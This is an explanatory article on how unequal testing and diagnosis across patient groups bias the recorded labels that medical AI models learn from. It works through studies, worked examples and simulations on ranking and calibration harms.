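# How unequal access to diagnosis distorts the labels that medical AI learns from

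## How a disease becomes a training label

Medical AI models that detect or predict disease mostly learn from records that hospitals, clinics and insurers already keep. A model uses a patient's recorded data (age, past illnesses, blood results, prescriptions) to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will soon develop it. To train one, developers need records of past patients, each labeled by whether the patient had or developed the disease. They usually take this label from a diagnosis in the record.

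A diagnosis enters a person's record only after someone has looked for the disease and found it. How hard clinicians look varies with the person's income, race, sex, insurance, location and existing illnesses. Epidemiologists use the term ascertainment bias for the error that arises when disease is more likely to be found in some people than in others.

### From illness to record

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman has mild cognitive impairment. Her memory has measurably declined, but she doesn't have dementia because she can still manage her own life. Kim, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* that 15% to 20% of older adults have the condition.

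Many diseases cause no symptoms at first, and during that period a diagnosis depends largely on luck. Catalog of Bias' *Diagnostic access bias* gives the example of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs and often causes no symptoms, so a diagnosis depends partly on access to tests. People whom doctors are already examining for something else are more likely to be diagnosed. According to *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions*, a work-up for urinary stones can include a CT scan, a look inside the bladder and an examination of the prostate, any of which may reveal an unrelated cancer.

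Later her daughter notices the unpaid bills, and someone has to decide that this is worth seeing a doctor about. According to *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning*, money and the severity of symptoms both affect that decision. People without paid leave tend to put off seeing a doctor about mild symptoms.

A disease may not be diagnosed in a single visit to a doctor. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* criticizes a comparison in which vaccinated children saw a doctor about seven times a year and unvaccinated children about twice. Doctors had over three times as many chances to find eczema, ear infections and speech delay in the vaccinated group, so the unvaccinated children looked healthier than they were. Few patients reach a specialist. *Selection bias in clinical research* (1985), an editorial, cites an estimate that of every 1,000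 people in a community, 250 consult a physician in a given month, nine enter a community hospital and one reaches a referral center. Three of the algorithms that Kim and colleagues reviewed used patients from two academic hospitals in Massachusetts.

Even if the woman gets her appointment, the doctor must still choose to test her, and some of the most direct evidence of unequal treatment concerns this step. Strokes are useful for studying it because later records can reveal that a patient had one even when the emergency department missed it. Using such records from Florida, Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that emergency departments missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less. Hispanic people, women, older people on Medicare (the US public insurance for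 the elderly) and rural residents are also less likely to get a timely stroke diagnosis, according to *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage*. For chronic illness, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, report that poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for certain diseases. Insurance can also rule out a test before the doctor makes a choice. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives the hypothetical case of an accurate but costly test that cheap policies do not cover.

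Tests can also be wrong, and more often for some people than for others. Kim and colleagues note that common short cognitive screening tests perform differently across racial, educational and language groups, and that they miss more cases than full neuropsychological testing. If the woman passes the short test despite her impairment, she probably never sees the neurologist who would have confirmed it, and her record now appears to show that she is healthy.

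Then somebody has to enter a code. Kim and colleagues cite a study that compared the Medicare claims of 5,784 older Americans with a cognitive assessment or a report from someone who answered for them. Diagnosis codes picked out 3% of the people with impairment short of dementia. A different code algorithm found 17% when the comparison also included dementia. Another team checked codes against a manual reading of 525 primary-care patients' notes and found that the codes picked out 60% of the cases. The studies differed in their patients and code lists, and also in their reference standards, since notes include only what a clinician noticed. Some cases are also missed because a doctor can enter a vague code, such as "other amnesia" or "age-related cognitive decline", instead of the specific one.

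Finally, many models predict what will happen over the coming months or years, so a case counts only if the diagnosis is later recorded in the same database. Cross and colleagues point out that poorer patients more often use several institutions, which may use different record systems. If a hospital across town diagnoses the woman, her own clinic's data may still show no cognitive diagnosis, just as it would for a healthy patient.

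The losses at each step multiply. Suppose ill people in a well-served group have a 90% chance of getting through each of six steps (seeking care, being seen, being tested, having the diagnosis confirmed, having it coded, and being followed up), and those in a badly served group have an 80% chance. Of 1,000 ill people in each group, the records would include 531 from the well-served group and 262 from the other, about half as many.

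### What a model learns from recorded diagnoses

Most of these models use supervised learning. Developers give a program many examples, each with inputs and a supposedly correct answer, called the label. The program guesses each label and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to bring its guesses closer to the labels. It then uses those numbers to assess new patients. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if an ill woman is labeled "healthy", the program lowers its estimate of disease risk for women like her.

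*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target, which is what a model is meant to predict, must be kept separate from the proxy that stands in for it. A recorded label, which comes from diagnosis codes, prescriptions or clinician-ordered tests, is a proxy for disease. A measured label comes from a test that researchers give to everyone, whatever their access to care, and is usually much closer to the target.

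The cost of the substitution fits on one line. If healthy people never get the code, then for any kind of patient:

P(code) = P(disease) × P(code, given disease)

A perfect model of the recorded label estimates the chance that a person has the disease and that it is discovered. Suppose two people each have a 20% risk of the disease, but the chance of discovering it if present is 90% for one and 50% for the other. The model will return 18% and 10%. Both are correct predictions of the label its developers chose, so better algorithms or more records of the same kind will only bring an imperfect model closer to these figures.

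### How developers score a model

Six measures recur in this literature. For the examples, suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 150 people, and 60 of those have the disease.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people whom the model flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom it leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90% |
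| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are ill | 60 of 150, or 40% |
| AUC (also AUROC) | Probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one | At 0.80, it orders 80 of 100 such pairs correctly; 0.50 is a coin toss |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and actual frequency | Of 200 people with a predicted risk of 10%, 20 turn out to be ill |
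| Observed-to-expected ratio | Cases that occurred divided by cases the model predicted; above 1 means it underestimated risk | 100 cases against 80 predicted gives 1.25 |

All six depend on knowing who is ill, and developers usually determine that from the same records that supplied the training labels. (When only some patients receive the definitive test, verification bias adds a further distortion.) In the earlier group with a 20% risk and a 50% chance of discovery, 200 of every 1,000 people are ill, but the records show only 100. The model also predicts 100 cases, so the observed-to-expected ratio appears to be a perfect 1.0 when the true ratio is 2.0. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, argue more generally that scoring a model against the proxy hides the unfairness that the proxy introduced.

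Among the algorithms that Kim and colleagues collected, a model that predicted diagnosis codes for mild cognitive impairment reached an AUC of 0.86. Three models scored against cognitive testing or clinical criteria reached 0.64, 0.67 and 0.72. Diagnosis codes seem easier to predict than impairment itself, though differences in patients and inputs may explain part of the gap.

### Three reasons why an outcome may be missing

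Many developers count untested patients as healthy. Statisticians prefer to treat an untested patient's outcome as missing and ask why it is missing. Their terms for the possible reasons are confusing. For example, outcomes are "missing at random" if, among patients with the same recorded data, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself.

An outcome is missing completely at random when the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the patient. For example, if a laboratory freezer fails and ruins one day's blood samples, the remaining results still represent all the patients.

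A label is missing at random when recorded characteristics explain who got the test. For example, a clinic might test everyone over 45 for diabetes and a random one in five younger patients. The tested patients would be older, on average, than the clinic's patients as a whole. But tested patients of any given age would resemble untested patients of the same age, and because age is recorded, an analyst could correct for the imbalance.

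A label is missing not at random when testing still depends on illness after the analyst has accounted for everything in the record. Imagine 200 patients with identical records. To the doctor, 100 of them look unwell, but the doctor doesn't record this. Of those 100, 40 have the disease, compared with 10 of the 100 who look fine. The doctor tests 80 of the unwell-looking patients and 20 of the others, and finds 34 cases in 100 tests. Among the 100 untested patients, the rate is 16%. An analyst who sees only the test results will estimate a rate of 34% for all 200 patients, but the true rate is 25%.

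Unequal access can produce either of the last two patterns. Poverty discourages testing and also raises the risk of many diseases, so it matters a lot whether the record includes a decent measure of poverty. An unrecorded obstacle to testing does not cause the same harm if it is unrelated to the disease. It is hard to tell which pattern holds because the missing results are the evidence that would settle it. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or from real differences in disease, and finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

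### Where the idea comes from

Epidemiologists worried about unequal diagnosis long before anyone trained a model on hospital data. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, an early catalog of research biases, noted that investigators could already scan large files of hospital admission diagnoses by computer. In clinical trials, the problem is called detection bias. Patients who know they received a drug may seek more care, and doctors who know may watch them more closely. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* identifies death from any cause as the only outcome free of this bias.

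Surveillance bias is a closely related problem that concerns populations. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define it as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from how people detect it rather than from actual risk. Although the bias was already known, only five of 43 studies of second cancers from 1990 to 1994 mentioned it, according to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for researchers.

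Closer monitoring does not explain every excess of disease either. An Italian group found more cancer in patients with immune-mediated inflammatory diseases, whom doctors test often, and critics suggested that surveillance was the reason. The group's response, *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E*, accepts that surveillance probably contributed in the first year. But extra testing alone should produce an early rise that fades once doctors have found the hidden cancers, and the odds of cancer were still 20% higher in the fifth year.

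The older paper *Symptoms and selection bias* argues that diagnostic routine alone can create a link between a symptom and a disease, and that researchers can reproduce this link in study after study even though it does not exist in the general population. A model trained on specialists' records will find such links too.

The idea came to machine learning through research on bail, the starting point of *The Selective Labels Problem*. Researchers learn whether a defendant skips a court date only if a judge released that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have relied on information missing from the data, which the literature calls unobservables. Labels are selective when, as here, a past human decision determined which outcomes the data include. In medicine, the doctor's decision to test plays the same role as the judge's decision to release. Mullainathan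 and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, raised a related concern about health data, in which both outcomes and inputs are measured with error, and warned that models could reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes. Researchers are still working on how to evaluate models under these conditions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to evaluation data that come from the same decision system developers hope to improve.

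### Health cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known early case of label bias in medicine involves the commercial risk scores that many US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely see. Their study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

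At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm was well calibrated for cost, which it was designed to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, discrimination, and reduced trust in medicine. They calculated that removing the gap in health at equal scores would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

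To isolate the label's effect, they also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The health-based model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in more than 3.5 million patients, and a label that combined cost with health cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

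Spending is not a diagnosis, so this problem is related to undertesting but not quite an example of it. Undertesting may still have affected the result. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses in the hospital's records, so if doctors were also slower to diagnose Black patients, the real difference in illness was larger than 4.8 against 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results point the same way as the counts, but they cover only patients who had those measurements.

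### Two problems that look similar

Label distortion from unequal access to diagnosis is distinct from noisy labels and unrepresentative data, which are also common but need different remedies.

Random labeling error affects all patients alike, as when a clerk mistypes one diagnosis code in fifty. Mhasawade and colleagues distinguish it from ascertainment bias by testing whether a person's group still helps predict the label once the person's true disease status is known. With random errors, group doesn't help, and because the errors blur recorded risk in the same way for every group, patients keep their places in the risk ranking. When an ill person's chance of receiving a code depends on their group, the ranking shifts, and sicker people can end up below healthier ones.

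A group may also be scarce in the dataset or absent from it. Cross and colleagues cite models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Most of them learned from images of light skin, and they do worse on dark skin. This problem could remain even if the few labels on dark skin were all correct, and the obvious remedy is more photographs of dark skin. But ascertainment bias can affect a group that is present in large numbers. Adding another 6,000 Black patients with the same spending pattern to the 2019 data would have made the cost predictions more precise without changing the gap in illness.

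## When untested patients are counted as healthy

Hospitals record the laboratory tests their doctors order, so researchers can easily count how often each group of patients is tested. But how badly the labels distort what a model learns depends on whether equally ill patients were equally likely to be tested, which is much harder to find out.

### How large the testing gaps are

Emergency departments are useful for studying unequal testing because patients arrive with every sort of complaint and generally don't choose their doctor. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau et al., 2024) compares testing of Black and White adults at two US teaching hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (336,824 visits) and Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor (541,310 visits). In the raw records, White patients got almost every test more often.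 In Boston, doctors ordered a complete blood count, a routine test, in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the median White patient was nine years older, and triage nurses had rated White patients as slightly more ill, so some of that gap is medically appropriate.

To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit at the same hospital, matching age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5). Dropping unmatched visits left 94,320 in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The gaps in testing shrank to about two percentage points or less. The gap was reversed for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, with Black patients getting more tests.

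Some of the same researchers had made an earlier comparison using MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of Beth Israel's records that many developers use to train models. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) counted tests in 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients, without matching the two groups. Black patients got seven of the nine tests significantly less often.

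| Test | All MIMIC-IV admissions | Matched visits, Boston | Matched visits, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (blood sugar, salts, kidney function) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture (a search for bacteria) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 0.1 (could be chance) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The figures are the White testing rate minus the Black testing rate, in percentage points. The first two columns are not independent, because the Boston emergency visits also come from MIMIC-IV.

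The unmatched column shows only that Black patients' true condition goes unseen more often. Matching gets closer to a comparison at equal risk, but four variables describe a patient only roughly. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues left out some others, such as past use of health care, because those may reflect unequal treatment. The triage score may reflect it too. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites several studies in which triage scores differed by race among patients with the same complaint. If nurses underrate Black patients' urgency, matching on the score pairs sicker Black patients with healthier White ones, and equal testing rates would then hide undertesting. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues got similar results when they reran the analysis without the score, which somewhat eases this concern. Matching also discarded nearly half of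 the Black patients' visits in Boston.

The records also don't show which testing rate was right. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps could reflect too little testing of one group or too much of the other.

Among the matched Boston visits, doctors ordered blood cultures in 10.3% of those by White patients and 9.5% of those by Black patients, so the rate for Black patients was about 8% lower. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those performed, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded bloodstream infections than they would with equal testing. This modest distortion is probably smaller still, because doctors tend to skip testing the least suspicious cases first.

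Other data are less consistent. Mupanomunda, Cosimi and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Use of Diagnostic Testing Vary by Race and Social Vulnerability*, counted test orders at 85 US hospitals during 2023. Across 2.4 million emergency visits, White patients got more of every test except a panel for respiratory viruses. Among 750,000 inpatient stays, Black patients got more blood counts, metabolic panels and blood cultures. These raw counts were not adjusted for age or diagnosis. *Images in Black and White* found from a national survey that, among older adults with abdominal pain in emergency departments, Black patients got significantly fewer CT and ultrasound scans than White patients.

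In intensive care, where staff watch everyone closely, racial gaps in monitoring are small. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, adjusted for severity of illness and found an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings in the first 24 hours for White patients, 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients. Age made more difference, with patients over 65 having their temperature taken about 12 times in that period and patients under 31 about 10 times. Laboratory tests, however, became less frequent with age.

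In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined lactate testing in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Lactate is a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose septic shock. The results look reassuring. After adjustment for illness and other factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds of being tested on the first day than White patients. Asian and Hispanic patients, women, and people with limited English had about the same odds as their comparison groups. Over the whole stay, women had 6% fewer measurements than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others.

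All 15,601 patients in the study already met the formal definition of sepsis, which in these records requires that a doctor first suspected an infection. The study therefore shows roughly equal treatment among patients whose sepsis someone had noticed. It can't show whether doctors noticed sepsis equally often in every group, which matters more for training labels.

### Why developers do it anyway

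Sepsis is also the clearest case of untested patients being counted as healthy. Under Sepsis-3, the current international definition, a patient has sepsis when a suspected infection comes with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Researchers infer a doctor's suspicion from orders, because a computer can't look it up. *A framework and analytical exploration for a data-driven update* applies the usual rule, which requires antibiotics and a body fluid sample. If the sample came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours, and if the antibiotics came first, the sample must follow within 24.

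*Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a 2016 model trained on data in which patients were labeled septic only if they had a culture order, antibiotics and the required rise in SOFA score. All other patients were labeled non-septic, including any whose infection nobody suspected.

The organ scores add a second way to miss a case. A liver score needs a bilirubin test, and a clotting score needs a platelet count. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, a 2026 study of an updated version of the scale, had no liver values for 27.7% of patients on the first day and assumed they were normal. If an infected patient's kidneys and liver each worsen by one point, the two-point rise counts as sepsis. But if the bilirubin test is missing, the recorded rise is only one point and the label is "no sepsis". *Acute kidney injury and length of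 ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* also scored unmeasured organs as normal, and warns that its scores probably understate how ill the patients were.

Developers have decent reasons for counting untested patients as healthy. Having clinicians read every chart in a large database would cost far too much. The obvious alternative is tested-only training, which uses only patients who had the test. About one in ten of the matched Boston visits included a blood culture, so this would discard about nine-tenths of the data. The model would also learn only from patients whom doctors already suspected of infection, when it is supposed to help with the ones they didn't suspect.

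Most untested patients really are healthy, because doctors skip tests they judge unnecessary, and that judgment is often right. The SOFA-2 study tested what happened when missing values were no longer assumed to be normal, but were estimated from the patient's other data by multiple imputation. The score became worse at separating patients who died within 30 days from those who survived.

The label now depends on everything that influences whether a test is ordered, medical or otherwise. In 2024 a national shortage of blood culture bottles led many US hospitals to restrict their use. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* reports that one hospital network cut cultures without raising its sepsis death rate, which suggests that doctors had been ordering many unnecessary ones. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during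 a single-set blood culture restriction* links the restrictions at another institution to later tests, later antibiotics and possibly higher mortality. Whether or not the restrictions harmed patients, a model trained on that year's records might learn that sepsis became rarer while bottles were scarce. Unequal access to care works like a lasting shortage that affects only some patients.

### The same disease in two groups

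Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 1,000 who are ill. Doctors test and diagnose 800 of the ill people in the first group and 500 in the second, and everyone else gets the label "healthy". The recorded rate of the disease is then 8% in the first group and 5% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both.

Suppose a model's inputs contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups. Trained on 1,300 recorded cases among 20,000 people, it learns a risk of 6.5% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. Separate models would have estimated 8% for the first group and 5% for the second, so the shared model leaves the first group worse off and the second better off.

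What happens when the inputs do contain hints about group follows from an equation in Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. Applied to this example, it reads:

predicted risk = P(first group, given inputs) × 8% + P(second group, given inputs) × 5%

If the inputs contain no information about group, both probabilities are one half and the model predicts 6.5%. If a patient's inputs make it 90% likely that she belongs to the second group, the model predicts 5.3%, and if they make it certain, 5%. So the better a model can infer group, the more closely it reproduces each group's rate of missed diagnosis. It doesn't need a "group" column, since a postcode or an X-ray may be enough. If the second group made up only a tenth of the patients, the 6.5% would rise to 7.7%, because most patients would then come from the better-tested group.

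A careful developer can make things worse by correcting the 6.5% model separately for each group. Suppose she compares its predictions with the recorded labels. The first group has 800 recorded cases and 650 predicted, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23. The second has 500 recorded and 650 predicted, a ratio of 0.77, so the model seems to exaggerate risk in the group that doctors undertested. If she adjusts the predictions to match the records, they become 8% and 5%, and the second group's predicted risk is now half its true risk. Before her correction, the ratio of true to predicted cases was 1.54 in both groups.

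### A causal model of unequal testing

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out in general terms when this sort of labeling makes a model rank one group's patients worse than another's. Their model has five variables. *A* is the patient's group, and *X* is the patient's recorded characteristics. *T* is 1 if a doctor tested the patient and 0 otherwise, *Y* is 1 if the patient truly has the disease, and *Ỹ* is the recorded label. The decision to test depends on both *A* and *X*. The recorded label is then a product:

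Ỹ = Y × T

An ill patient (*Y* = 1) who is not tested (*T* = 0) gets the label 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a healthy patient. Tests are perfectly accurate in this model, but it also covers faulty tests if *T* means "tested, with a correct result". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) starts from the same equation and uses an expectation-maximization method to estimate the hidden values of *Y*.

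Two definitions keep apart things that are easy to confuse. Disparate censorship means that the groups have different overall testing rates:

P(T = 1 | group 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | group 1)

Undertesting compares patients at the same risk *r* of disease. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | group 0, r) − P(T = 1 | group 1, r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up, over all levels of risk, how much more testing group 0 gets than group 1. Levels where group 1 gets more count as zero, so a surplus of tests for group 1 at one level can't cancel a shortage at another.

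Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose a clinic tests 90% of its high-risk patients and 10% of its low-risk patients, whatever their group. If half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1 are at high risk, the clinic tests 50% of group 0 and 26% of group 1, which is disparate censorship without undertesting. If the clinic then cuts its testing of high-risk patients in group 0 to 42%, both groups have an overall testing rate of 26%, but a high-risk patient in group 0 is less than half as likely to be tested as one in group 1. The raw gaps in MIMIC-IV therefore don't prove undertesting, and the lack of a raw gap doesn't prove that a hospital treats its patients alike.

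Undertesting makes labels wrong only when ill patients go untested. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call these patients missed positives. Healthy people who go untested would have been labeled 0 anyway.

### When the ranking suffers

The study measured the damage with two forms of AUC, a measure of ranking, because clinicians with limited resources often treat the patients at the top of a list. The within-group AUC is the ordinary AUC computed for one group alone. The cross-group AUC compares ill people from one group with healthy people from the other. There is a performance gap if the two within-group AUCs differ, or if the cross-group AUC changes when the groups swap roles.

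In the first of Chang, Sjoding and Wiens's three settings, the groups have the same spread of recorded characteristics, and the same characteristics imply the same risk. However unequal the testing, there is no gap, because the model can't tell the groups apart and makes the same errors for each, as in the 6.5% example. They consider this setting unlikely in practice.

In the second setting, the same characteristics still imply the same risk, but one group has more high-risk people, perhaps because poverty or high blood pressure is more common there. Doctors test everyone whose risk score exceeds a threshold, plus a few people below it, and the threshold may differ between groups. The theorem for this setting guarantees that the gap shrinks to zero, given enough data, if the undertested group has the lower risk or if there are no missed positives.

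It matters whether the under-tested group is the high-risk or the low-risk one, because the mix of patients changes with the risk score. Suppose that everyone with a score above 5 is ill, and that between scores of 5 and 8 doctors test all the ill patients in the low-risk group but only 5% of those in the high-risk group. At a score of 6, half of the patients come from each group, so 52.5% get a positive label. At a score of 7, nine-tenths come from the high-risk group, so only 14.5% do. In the labels, patients therefore appear healthier as their scores rise.

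If the low-risk group is undertested instead, the share of positive labels is still 52.5% at a score of 6 but 90.5% at a score of 7. Many ill people are still wrongly labeled healthy, but the share of positive labels rises with risk, so a model can learn the correct order from the labels.

In the third setting, the groups have the same characteristics, but those characteristics mean different things in each group. Heart attacks are the standard example, since women's symptoms may differ from men's. Under the second theorem, there is no gap in the long run if the chance of a test rises with the true risk within each group and the model takes group as an input. This holds even if doctors are much stricter about testing one group, as long as they test the sickest members of each group first. If they look for men's symptoms in women, they will test some women at low risk and miss others at high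 risk, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorems describe when a gap must disappear, but they don't prove that one appears when the conditions fail, so Chang, Sjoding and Wiens ran simulations. They generated patients, half in each of two groups, with ten characteristics each. They trained models on 2,000 patients and tested them on 20,000 others whose true condition they knew. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

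In the second setting, when all ill patients in both groups were tested, within-group AUC was 0.983 for the low-risk group and 0.990 for the high-risk group. The simulated doctors then raised the threshold for testing the high-risk group until 68% of its members had a wrong label. The within-group gap grew from 0.007 to 0.050, and the cross-group gap from 0.039 to 0.166. The low-risk group's AUC fell further, to 0.850, even though all its ill members were still tested, while the high-risk group's fell to 0.900. Most ill members of the low-risk group had scores just above the cutoff, where they resembled the many high-risk patients wrongly labeled healthy.

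When the doctors instead raised the threshold for testing the low-risk group, almost all of its ill members received a "healthy" label, but the within-group gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between about 0.04 and 0.06. The gaps disappeared when both groups had the same average risk and widened as the averages moved apart.

In the third setting, the researchers gradually rotated the rule that determined who in the second group was ill but left the testing rule unchanged. In one series, they rotated four of the ten characteristics. When both groups faced the same testing threshold, the gap in within-group AUC rose from 0.002 without rotation to 0.134 at a half-turn. Using the same testing criteria for both groups therefore does not prevent a gap when the disease looks different in one of them.

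In the same series, the theorem's conditions hold when there is no rotation, so the gap should tend to zero. But it was still 0.143 when the simulated doctors applied the strictest threshold to the second group. Evidently, 2,000 training patients were far too few for the guarantee to take effect.

All this depends on strong assumptions. Simulated doctors follow sharp thresholds, and *X* includes every direct cause of the disease, so a doctor never acts on a sign, such as pallor, that the record doesn't mention. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens expect their assumptions to hold partly in practice but say the extent is unclear. The theory is also hard to apply, because a hospital would need to know which group has the higher risk and whether that group is undertested, and missing diagnoses make both hard to determine. They call detecting undertesting in the third setting an open question.

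### What an equal ranking can hide

A model can harm undertested patients even when its AUC shows no performance gap, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose that undertesting halves the recorded rate of disease at every level of risk, so that patients with true risks of 40%, 20% and 10% get predictions of 20%, 10% and 5%. The ranking is still correct, so the AUC is the same as it would have been with perfect labels. But if a hospital offers a follow-up scan to everyone whose predicted risk is at least 15%, the patients with a true risk of 20% should get the scan and don't.

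If the halving of risk affects one group and the model can tell the groups apart, the cross-group AUC will reveal some of it, because the model will give a patient in that group with a true risk of 40% the same score as a patient in the other group with a true risk of 20%. If the model can't tell the groups apart, everyone's risk will be too low by the same factor, and no comparison between groups will detect it. If a hospital uses the scores only to choose the 50 sickest patients on a ward, a correct ranking is enough, but a fixed cutoff requires correct probabilities. When those are too low, doctors who follow the model will order fewer tests, and the next set of labels will be even worse.

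### Experiments that erased diagnoses on purpose

The harm is hard to measure directly because real records rarely include the true condition of untested patients. Medical imaging researchers have got around this by taking a labeled dataset, treating its labels as correct, and deliberately erasing some of the diagnoses. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) did this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, using five public datasets of skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The 2025 primer by Jones and Glocker presents the same experiments.

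The researchers first measured how easily a model can tell the groups apart from the image alone, which they call subgroup separability. For each dataset and each way of dividing patients (by sex, age, race or skin type), they trained a model to predict the patient's group. The AUC for predicting sex was only 0.64 from retinal photographs, but at least 0.98 from chest X-rays. The AUC for predicting race from chest X-rays was about 0.94 to 0.95.

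The researchers then picked one group in each pairing, relabeled a random 25% of its positive cases as negative, and trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. They scored all the models against the original labels. Where the AUC for guessing the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above that, the models became less accurate for the relabeled group, and the drop grew as the groups became easier to tell apart. Accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall, except in one chest X-ray dataset divided by sex, perhaps because the model had in effect learned from each sex separately and so had fewer examples of each.

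The theory predicted that when a model can't tell the groups apart, both should get worse together. The experiments found hardly any damage in those cases, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a patient's image implies a 60% chance of disease, and the model reports disease above 50%. If the model can tell that she belongs to the relabeled group, where a quarter of positive labels are missing, it learns 60% × 0.75 = 45% and calls her healthy. If it can't tell, and the groups are equal in size, only 12.5% of all positive labels are missing, so it learns 60% × 0.875 = 52.5% and calls her ill. With heavy enough undertesting, or a large enough undertested group, this model would call her healthy too.

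Jones and colleagues also tested whether the models used patients' group. They froze each trained disease model and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Because the altered labels made group useful for prediction, models trained on them stored more information about group when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant pattern of this kind.

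The experiments removed diagnoses at random, whereas in practice doctors are more likely to miss mild or unusual cases. Some of the labels treated as correct may also have been wrong from the start. Unlike the hospital data, however, the experiments can isolate one cause.

A follow-up study shows that much also depends on the labels developers use to choose a model's cutoff. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images either by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly, or into three random groups, which it could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they relabeled images from 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense. Scanner manufacturer is a poor stand-in for race or income, and density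 is not a disease, but the same mechanics apply when untested patients are counted as healthy.

The researchers set each cutoff so that the model gave false alarms on 10% of non-dense images in a separate validation set. They then mislabeled some dense images as non-dense in the largest group, which made up 89% of the images. With correct validation labels, sensitivity in that group fell from 0.915 to 0.898. When the validation labels had the same errors as the training labels, it fell to 0.518. Correct flags on mislabeled dense images were counted as false alarms, so a higher cutoff was needed to keep the apparent false alarm rate at 10%. At that cutoff, the true false alarm rate in the group was about 1%, and the model missed nearly half of the group's dense images.

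For small groups, however, sensitivity fell even with a correct validation set. When the errors affected scanners that supplied only 2.7% of the images, sensitivity for those scanners fell from 0.923 to 0.750, because the other 97% of images determined the cutoff.

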